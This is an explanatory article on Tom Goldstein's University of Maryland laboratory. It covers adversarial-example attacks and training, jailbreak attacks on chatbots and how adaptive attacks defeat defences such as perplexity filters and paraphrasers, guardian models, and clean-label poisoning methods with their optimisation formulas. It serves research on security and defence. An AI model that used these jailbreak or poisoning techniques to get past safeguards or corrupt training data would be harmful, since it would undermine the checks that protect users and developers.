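# Tom Goldstein's laboratory at the University of Maryland: adversarial robustness, data poisoning and language-model security

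## The laboratory and the basic ideas of attacking and defending a model

Tom Goldstein is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland whose group studies how to attack and defend machine-learning models. Since 2018 the group has published attacks on image classifiers and their training data, a way to make classifiers more resistant to attack with little extra computation, a statistical watermark for machine-written text, and a test of simple defences for chatbots.

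Goldstein came to security from numerical optimisation, the search for the numbers that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. He earned a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA in 2010 and then held research posts at Rice and Stanford, according to the University of Maryland's *Tom Goldstein* page. His earlier applications included medical imaging, according to the *Thomas Goldstein* page at UMIACS, Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies. The move to security was smaller than it looks, because training a neural network and attacking one are both optimisation problems.

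Goldstein now holds the Volpi-Cupal chair and directs the university's Center for Machine Learning, which he took over as interim director in July 2022. He is also a co-principal investigator of TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI that began in 2023 with $20 million from the US National Science Foundation, and he leads its work on methods and metrics. Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* describes a four-year security project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with Goldstein as principal investigator. The project aims to develop better practical defences against deception, defences with mathematical proofs that certain attacks cannot succeed, and a better theory of why models are vulnerable.

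Students and postdocs led most of the papers. Ali Shafahi, who arrived with a doctorate in civil engineering, was first author of the papers on "free" adversarial training and Poison Frogs, the group's first attack using correctly labelled training images. Ronny Huang, a physicist from MIT, and Jonas Geiping, then a postdoc and now a group leader in Tübingen, also worked on poisoning. Avi Schwarzschild built a common benchmark for poisoning attacks. Micah Goldblum, who co-authored much of this work, earned his doctorate at Maryland and is now an assistant professor at Columbia. John Kirchenbauer led the work on the text watermark, and Neel Jain led the 2023 paper on jailbreak defences.

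By 2026 a good part of the group's effort had moved to how language models compute. In February, Goldstein spoke in Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2026) on alternatives to the usual "reasoning" model, which improves its answers by writing out long intermediate text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) present the group's main alternative in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has eight layers, and the middle four form a block that can run repeatedly on its own output before the model produces a word. With 32 passes the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The intermediate results stay in latent space, as lists of numbers inside the network. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, and on reasoning benchmarks it kept improving with more passes, up to roughly the computing load of a 50-billion-parameter model. *LoopCoder-v2*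 (2026) reports that each pass adds delay and that standard implementations also need more memory for every loop. Latent reasoning also has a safety drawback, since it leaves no written record for a person to check.

Security work has also continued. Goldblum's CV at Columbia Engineering (2025) lists a preprint with Goldstein, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*.

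In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2022, Goldstein, under the username tomgoldsteincs, wrote that AI systems are "MUCH easier to hack than classical systems". Hacking ordinary software depends on a programmer's subtle mistake, which is hard to find in a large codebase, and automatic tools can often catch such mistakes before release. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters that nobody understands, and he thought any competent AI programmer could quickly find a weakness in one. He added that attacks worked better on vision systems than on language systems, but that the gap might close within a year or two. That was a good guess, as the group's own jailbreak paper appeared the following year. On superintelligence, he quoted Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and called such dangers too far away to study or prepare for. He wrote this four weeks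 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his view of superintelligence has held up much worse than his remarks on security.

### Three points of attack

The group's work falls into three parts according to what the attacker has access to. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, so the model is flawed before anyone uses it. The third part, on machine-written text, differs because the model works as intended. Someone passes off its output as human writing, and the defender is whoever needs to know where the text came from.

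Any claim that a model is safe from attack depends on a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might hope, because attacks designed for one model often transfer to others. In the Reddit session, Goldstein described LowKey, a tool from his laboratory that alters photographs to defeat several known face-recognition models at once. The altered photographs also defeated Amazon's commercial system, which the group could not inspect. But attacks don't always transfer, even between similar models. The group also designed sweaters with a pattern that hides the wearer from the object detector YOLOv2. The sweaters worked against its successor,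 YOLOv3, but failed against a fairly similar smaller version.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An image classifier takes in a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is, and it is low when the correct label gets a high probability. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if each number in the calculation increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

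The result is an adversarial example, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as an altered image that is close to the original on some stated measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, which the attacker must keep within a bound, ε (epsilon). A common bound is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and hard to see. The bound only crudely reflects whether a person would notice the change. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel would far exceed the bound but look the same to anybody, while the sweater is very noticeable and still fools the detector.

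The standard way of finding such examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and sgn keeps only its sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. An older, weaker attack takes a single large step of size ε.

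PGD can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, since the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they said a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

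Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence: attack the model throughout training, and train it on the results. As a formula,

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker picks the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The defender then picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the computer runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces the images with the altered versions, takes one ordinary training step and repeats.

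On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly but almost none under such an attack, so this was real progress, though the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs. Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because PGD with seven steps adds seven gradient calculations to every training step. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. The Maryland group developed free adversarial training to reduce the extra computation.

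A small worst-case loss would guarantee that no allowed attack works, but PGD only finds a high loss, which may not be the highest possible. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may reveal a lower figure.

### Next tokens and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 65,536 tokens in the model that Geiping and colleagues built. After "The zookeeper fed the", an example from VentureBeat, both "panda" and "lion" are plausible, but most other tokens are not. The software draws one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, point out that this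 commits the model to a token at every step, before it can compare several continuations. Because the draw is usually random, one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Whoever runs the software can also make some tokens slightly more likely to be drawn, which is how the group's text watermark works.

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Jailbreaks are related to adversarial examples but differ in three ways. There is no original input to stay close to, so the attacker can type anything, without a limit ε. Text is made of whole tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which token to swap for which. (The group had a method for this kind of search by early 2023, when Wen, Jain and colleagues used gradients to find effective prompts for image generators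 and text classifiers.) Success is also harder to define than it is for a wrong label, because it takes judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer gives real help with something harmful.

### Why a defence is hard to test

An attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A new defence usually comes with experiments in which known attacks fail, but those experiments can be very weak evidence that other attacks would fail too.

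In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defence disrupted the gradient an attacker follows to find them. Some defences included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, or ran so many computations in a row that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

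An attacker can get around each trick in a fairly simple way. The attacker handles rounding by running the real defence forwards but substituting a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. These are adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

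| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its authors reported | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or rebuilding the image first | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Coarse recoding of pixels plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46% | 47% |

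The datasets and bounds differ, so the figures compare better across a row than down a column, except in the last two rows, which both use CIFAR-10 with the same ε. Recoding the pixels made adversarial training less accurate under attack, although it had seemed to raise accuracy from 46% to 80%. The problem was already visible in the original results, where adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. Similar signs are a single-step attack that beats a many-step one and an attack that still fails when ε is large enough to allow any image.

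A fair test therefore has to fix several things before it starts, including the attacker's knowledge and budget (ε or its equivalent). Athalye and colleagues distrust the labels white-box and black-box because different papers use them differently. They prefer to list the specifics: architecture, parameters, training method, training data, any randomness, and whether the attacker may query the model. They see no sense in setting a low limit on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has added no robustness.

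The success criterion can change a result just as much. Causing any error is easier than causing one particular error, so a defender who reports only attacks that aim for a particular error has picked the test that is easier to pass. The result also depends on how several attacks are scored together. If two attacks fool a classifier on opposite halves of the images, its accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can choose the better attack for each image.

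Finally, the number of trials matters whenever the system behaves randomly. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a defense based on random resizing, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten of ten trials, and accuracy still fell to zero. For a chatbot, it often makes more sense to count an attack as successful if it works even once, since one harmful answer may be all the attacker wants. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

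## Attacks on a finished model: cheaper adversarial training and simple defences against jailbreaks

Adversarial training was one of the few defences that still worked against the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, but most laboratories lacked the computing power to use it on large datasets. With K-step PGD, it takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 minutes, or nearly four days, with seven-step PGD. An earlier team had needed 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet.

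### Free adversarial training

Software computes a network's gradients in a backward pass, which works through the layers from the loss towards the input. Ordinary training stops when it has the gradients for the parameters. If the pass continues one layer further, to the pixels, it also yields the gradient that an attacker needs, at almost no extra cost. Free adversarial training uses both gradients at once:

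$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

The parameters θ move to lower the loss, with learning rate τ, while the perturbation δ moves to raise it. Clipping δ keeps every pixel's change within ε.

One pass gives only one attack step, and a strong attack needs several. Shafahi and colleagues therefore train on the same minibatch, the small group of images used in one training step, m times in a row. They divide the number of epochs (runs through the whole dataset) by m, so the total number of training steps stays the same. With m = 8, a schedule of 200 epochs becomes 25 epochs with eight steps on each minibatch. Each new minibatch starts with the perturbation left from the previous one. Unlike in PGD, the parameters change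 after every attack step, so the perturbation is always based on the network as it was before its latest update.

Repeating the same images could make a network forget the others. To measure this separately, Shafahi and colleagues added the repeats to ordinary training, without any attack. Accuracy fell sharply for large m, but at m = 16 it was still above the 87.25% that the seven-step PGD model scores on unaltered images. The full method gave these results on CIFAR-10:

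| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

At m = 8, free training took about a seventh of the time of PGD training. Its one-point lead in robust accuracy nearly disappears under an attack with a different loss (46.60% against 46.52%), so the two methods are effectively tied on robustness, with free training slightly worse on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, free training with m = 8 was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around several images and found it as smooth as for the PGD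 model, which is evidence that free training doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, the weakness that had caused many other defences to fail.

The group trained classifiers on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in about two days on four GPUs. Robust accuracy was 40% at m = 8 and 43% at m = 4, while PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to less than 0.1%. But the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, a quarter of the usual bound on CIFAR-10, and even at m = 4 accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76% to 64%. With a bound of 4 levels, robust accuracy was 31.8% for free training and 36.3% for training with two-step PGD, which took 3.46 times as long. A deeper network raised free training's result to 36.0% but took 2.4 times as long to train, which used up more than half of the time saved.

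### A single step from a random start

Each step of free training uses a single attack step of full size ε. Researchers had long dismissed this attack as useless for training, because networks trained on it had no resistance to PGD. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that free training worked anyway because of its starting point. It starts each minibatch with the perturbation left over from the previous one. That perturbation was made for different images, so there is little reason to expect it to be a good attack on the new ones, and perhaps any nonzero start would work.

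They tested this by training networks with a single attack step from different starting points. Accuracy under PGD was 0% when the step started from zero, 42.4% when it started from the previous minibatch's perturbation, and 44.0% when it started from random noise. Lengthening the step from 8 brightness levels to 10 raised the last figure to 46.1%, about the same as free training, so the repeats were unnecessary.

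Wong and colleagues then added two general speed-ups: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. Single-step training now reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on one GPU, compared with more than ten hours for the original free method. That comparison overstates the benefit of the single step, since the six-minute network was also smaller. With the same network and the same speed-ups, free training and seven-step PGD each took about 17 minutes. Free training had therefore lost its sevenfold speed advantage over PGD on CIFAR-10, largely because it benefited less from the new learning-rate schedule. A longer PGD run was still more accurate, reaching 50.7% in 69 minutes, several points above the faster methods. On ImageNet, the single step matched free training's 43% in 12 hours instead of 52.

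A network trained on such a weak attack might only look robust. Wong and colleagues checked this on small classifiers of handwritten digits, for which they could calculate the exact share of images that no allowed change would cause the network to misclassify. The share was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The calculation is too slow for larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures still come from testing the networks with attacks.

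Single-step training can also fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0% within a couple of epochs. Meanwhile, accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. A single step from zero changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network can learn to resist those changes but not the ones in between. PGD attacks on a collapsed network did tend to settle on the in-between values. A random start makes the training examples more varied, but it doesn't help if the step is too long. With a step of 2ε, which pushes every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, the network collapsed again. A safeguard that takes little compute is to run a short PGD attack on one minibatch after each epoch and stop training if accuracy plunges.

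Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *SORA*. They tested a collapsed network with single-step attacks of many sizes. Its accuracy was high for some sizes and low for others, which suggests that it had fitted particular sizes of change. Their remedy varies the step at random and adjusts its maximum length during training. They also compare the pixel gradient before and after the attack step. If the two gradients point in different directions, the loss has become strongly curved and collapse is near. In one run, this warning sign appeared about 50 minibatches before the accuracy figures diverged. The comparison adds almost no computation, because the backward pass that updates the parameters also produces the later gradient, as in free training.

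Free training remains useful when someone needs many robust models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, applied it to 36 ImageNet architectures and found that adversarial examples made on the resulting robust models fooled other models more often than examples made on ordinary models did. Robust models averaged 48% accuracy on examples made on ordinary models, but only 13% on examples made on other robust models. Ordinary models also did worse on examples from robust models, with 27% accuracy compared with 33%. A laboratory that publishes a robust model may therefore be helping attackers fool other people's models. All the robust models came from free training, so other kinds of adversarial training may not have the same effect.

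The Maryland group also applied the method to language. FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2019, adds small perturbations to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient steps work as they do on pixels. FreeLB was designed to improve performance on ordinary language tasks. Improving security this way is harder, because a slightly altered embedding usually matches no token that an attacker could type.

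### Four baseline defences against jailbreaks

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automatic search that finds jailbreaks by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues responded in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) by adapting defences from research on images and testing them on open models with about 7 billion parameters. They meant these defences as a starting point for better ones.

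The simplest is a perplexity filter. It computes the average improbability of the tokens in a prompt X and blocks the prompt unless

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it, and $|X|$ is the number of tokens. Jain and colleagues set the threshold T at the highest value for any plainly worded prompt in a collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore lets all those requests through and leaves the model to refuse them. Its only job is to catch the gibberish. A stricter version checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so that a short burst of gibberish can't hide in a long, fluent text.

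In paraphrasing, another model, here ChatGPT, rewrites the prompt before the chatbot receives it. This is meant to keep the request but remove the string added by the attacker. Retokenisation keeps the wording but splits some tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", to break up the exact combination of tokens that the attack relies on.

Finding one attack string can take hours on several GPUs, so Jain and colleagues could not make new ones at every step of adversarial training. They instead mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data, with refusals as the correct answers.

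| Defence | Attack success, without and with the defence | Cost to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna 79% → 0%; Guanaco 96% → 0% | Blocks 6% on average, or 9% with windows |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 79% → 5%; Guanaco 96% → 33% | Answer quality falls by about 10% to 15% |
| Retokenisation | Vicuna 79% → 52%; Guanaco 95% → 52% | Quality score falls from 54 to 48 (Vicuna) and from 53 to 49 (Guanaco) |
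| Training on human-written harmful prompts | Alpaca 96% → 95% | Quality score falls from 49 to 47 |

Paraphrasing worked better than its results suggest, because Guanaco answered 31% of the harmful requests even with no attack. Paraphrasing removed almost everything that the attack had added. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of the requests from the start. Retokenisation made Vicuna answer more of the harmful requests that carried no attack string (11%, up from 6%), apparently because the model's safety training had covered only text split in the normal way.

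Adversarial training failed, but the test was hardly fair because the model never trained on the kind of attack it later faced. A variant that also trained the model away from harmful answers made it repeat single words regardless of the prompt.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that blocks up to one harmless prompt in ten is too strict for a public chatbot. They suggest using it to trigger another defence. A flagged prompt could go to the paraphraser, so a user whose prompt was harmless would get a slightly worse answer instead of none.

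### Whether text is harder to attack

Defences of this kind had failed repeatedly on images once attackers adapted to them, so Jain and colleagues tried adaptive attacks too. Paraphrasing looked breakable, because with full knowledge of the paraphrasing model they found an input that made it reproduce an attack string exactly. The perplexity filter held up better. They struggled to find strings that were both effective and probable, and at the strongest search setting that still worked, only 20% of the strings passed the windowed filter. Changing the length of the string raised that share to 32%, and those strings also worked more often.

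Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the discreteness of text. An attack on an image can succeed after one to five gradient calculations, and an attacker can usually fool a classifier and a detector together because there are thousands of pixel values to adjust. The text attack used 513,000 model evaluations, and a string of 20 tokens leaves much less room to satisfy two aims at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of length 20. Each extra token multiplies that number by 32,000 while the attacker's computing budget stays the same, so a longer string isn't necessarily better.

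Jain and colleagues therefore propose a threat model for language models with a low limit on the attacker's computing time, measured in model evaluations. Athalye and colleagues had seen no sense in such a limit. An attack on a language model already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as one on an image, so a defence that increases this further may make the attack impractical. Jain and colleagues also give more weight to grey-box attackers, who don't know the filter's or paraphraser's parameters, because commercial systems keep these secret.

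The argument's weakness is that it covers only one way of finding jailbreaks. The automatic search produces improbable text, so a filter forces it to look for text that is probable as well as effective. A jailbreak in ordinary prose is already probable and can pass the filter without becoming less effective. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that the perplexity filter was the best defence tested against gibberish strings but failed against PAIR, in which a language model writes the jailbreaks. An adaptive version of PAIR succeeded between 12% and 98% of the time, depending on the model under attack.

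Newer defences have fared little better under adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve of them, most with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable. Jain and colleagues were therefore right about the search methods of 2023, which they had warned might improve. But an attacker doesn't need a gradient, so the difficulty of using one is a poor basis for security. Nasr and colleagues also reject tight limits on an attacker's computation, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

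*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) says that safety claims need adaptive testing to be credible. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) still lists perplexity filters and paraphrasing among the defences that researchers compare, which is the role Jain and colleagues intended for them.

### Models that check other models

The group's later defences use language models to judge meaning, which a perplexity filter can't do. *AegisLLM*, by Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, divides the work among four components, each a language model with its own instructions or a simple program. An orchestrator decides whether a request is safe. If it is, a responder answers it and an evaluator checks the answer. If either check fails, a deflector refuses. An automatic procedure improves the instructions using about a hundred labelled examples, without retraining the underlying model.

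With Llama-3-8B, AegisLLM cut the score on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark on which lower is better, from 0.078 to 0.038. It still answered 88.5% of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Two defences that retrain the model scored lower on StrongREJECT, at about 0.02, but refused half of the harmless prompts. AegisLLM offers a better compromise for ordinary users. However, StrongREJECT uses a fixed set of attacks, so the scores don't measure how well the system would resist someone who writes prompts specifically to fool the orchestrator and the evaluator.

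Cai and colleagues also tested whether the system could suppress hazardous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer weapons, accuracy fell to between 25% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The deflector answers flagged questions by choosing an option at random, so the low accuracy shows only that the orchestrator recognised nearly all the questions. The responder still has the knowledge and can use it to answer any question that gets past the checks.

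Most guardian models check a chatbot's conversations for fixed categories of harm, such as violence or hate speech. They would have missed the Air Canada chatbot's mistaken offer of refunds, for which a tribunal held the airline responsible. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guardian models to check conversations against rules written by whoever runs the chatbot. One such rule, given in UMIACS's *UMD and Capital One Team Reinvent AI Guardrails*, is "do not reveal other users' medical appointments".

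The training data contain 40,000 sets of rules with matching conversations, some of which break the rules. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a whole policy at once, and human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels they checked. On a separate test with new rules, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached an F1 score of 73.1. (F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct; 100 is perfect.) GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, scored 70.1, and Meta's guardian LlamaGuard3 scored 13.1. The test favours DynaGuard somewhat, since the same team built both the test and the training data in a similar way. On six established safety benchmarks DynaGuard averaged 81.1, just behind the best existing guardian at 81.5, so its flexibility did little to reduce its performance on standard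 tests.

DynaGuard can also explain which rule an answer broke, and the chatbot can use the explanation to try again. Hoover and colleagues tried this with the small model Ministral-8B on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three other guardians brought no improvement. Some of the test conversations include users who try to talk the chatbot into breaking its rules, but the published results include no attack optimised against DynaGuard itself.

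## Poisoned training data that looks correctly labelled

Jailbreaks and adversarial examples work only if the attacker controls the input to the trained model, but some forms of data poisoning don't require this control.

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to call one particular photograph of an aeroplane a frog. The crudest method is to slip that photograph into the training data with the label "frog". A large network will memorise it, but anyone who checks the labels will see the mistake. An adversarial example would mean altering the aeroplane photograph itself. With a backdoor, the attacker plants a trigger during training, such as a small coloured patch, and must later add the same patch to the aeroplane. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker slightly alters some photographs of frogs. They still look like frogs and carry the label "frog", and the aeroplane photograph stays exactly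 as it was. (The categories overlap a little, since a backdoor can also use correctly labelled images.)

Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who controls neither the labels nor the input they want misclassified. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's message. The retailer can't edit that message, but can send emails to people whose mail ends up in the filter's training data. With images, an attacker may only need to post them online and wait for a program to collect them as training data.

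### Feature collision

Many developers take a network that someone else has trained and train only the last layer on their own images. The other layers stay fixed and turn each image into a point in feature space, where the last layer draws a boundary between the classes. Popular pretrained networks are public, so an attacker can calculate the same points.

Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image $b$ (the frog) and a target $t$ (the aeroplane), and search for a poison $p$ that solves

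$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the position of image $x$ in feature space. The first term is small when the poison and the target lie at almost the same point, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the frog's. The number β sets the balance between them. Both terms can be small at once for the same reason that adversarial examples exist: a slight change in pixels can move an image a long way in feature space.

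Before retraining, the network would classify the poison as an aeroplane. Because the poison is labelled "frog", retraining moves the boundary until the poison falls on the frog side. The target lies at nearly the same point but isn't in the training data, so retraining does nothing to keep it on the aeroplane side, and it usually ends up on the frog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, by retraining its last layer on 900 images each of dogs and fish to tell the two apart. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target and a single poisoned training image, and every attack succeeded. The retrained network gave the wrong label a median probability of 99.6%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points and at most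 0.4, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

They attribute the perfect score to the last layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801). With more unknowns than equations, there is always a solution that fits every example, including the poison. They warn against expecting 100% success against transfer learning in general. With far more images than weights, the last layer might have to misclassify the poison, and the target would then keep its original classification.

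The attack is much harder when every layer can change. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from trained weights and training for ten more epochs on data that included the poison. A single poison image failed. The decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features were again grouped with those of the other frogs, which in effect corrected the flaw that the attack relied on.

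To prevent this, they made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each. The network could no longer learn features that separated the target from all the poisons, so retraining moved the target into the wrong class with them. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisons were frogs, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for those the network had classified with the least confidence. The overlay makes it less clear that the poisons count as correctly labelled, although Shafahi and colleagues found it often hard to notice in such small images.

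Feature collision also depends on knowing the network that computes the features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, loosened this requirement by surrounding the target with poisons instead of placing them on top of it. If the target lies inside the shape whose corners are the poisons (a convex polytope), its features are a weighted average of theirs:

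$$f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

If the last layer is linear, the target's scores are the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If all the poisons are classified as frogs, the target must be too, whatever the layer's exact weights. The attacker can arrange this in several known networks at once and hope it also holds in an unknown one.

### Reaching networks trained from scratch

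A network that starts from random weights has no settled feature space in which to arrange a collision. The attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{X_p} L\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p; \theta)$$

In the inner problem, the victim trains the network as usual on clean images $X_c$ and poisons $X_p$, which produces the parameters $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisons so that the trained network gives the target $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of each pixel through all of training, which takes far too much computation for a deep network.

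In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) calculated how a change to the poisons would alter the target's loss only two training steps later, and adjusted the poisons accordingly. Poisons made with one network worked only on that network at that stage of its training, so Huang and colleagues used 24 networks at different stages and restarted each from new random weights when it finished training.

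With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, between 40% and 90% of MetaPoison attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded when the two were compared on networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues examined a fine-tuned network and found that MetaPoison's images did not gather around the target in feature space, so the attack must work by some means other than feature collision. MetaPoison also succeeded more than 15% of the time against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its architecture and training settings, when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

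MetaPoison's main drawback was the computing it required. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that poisoning ImageNet with it would take more than 500 GPU-days. Their own method needs under four GPU-hours. It starts from the crude attack of adding the target with a false label. That image would affect training only through its gradient, which pushes the parameters towards the wrong answer. An attacker who can't add it can instead alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

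$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, for the target with its false label, and $g_p$ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The quantity is zero when the two point in exactly the same direction. Each training step that fits the poisons then also teaches the network the wrong answer for the target.

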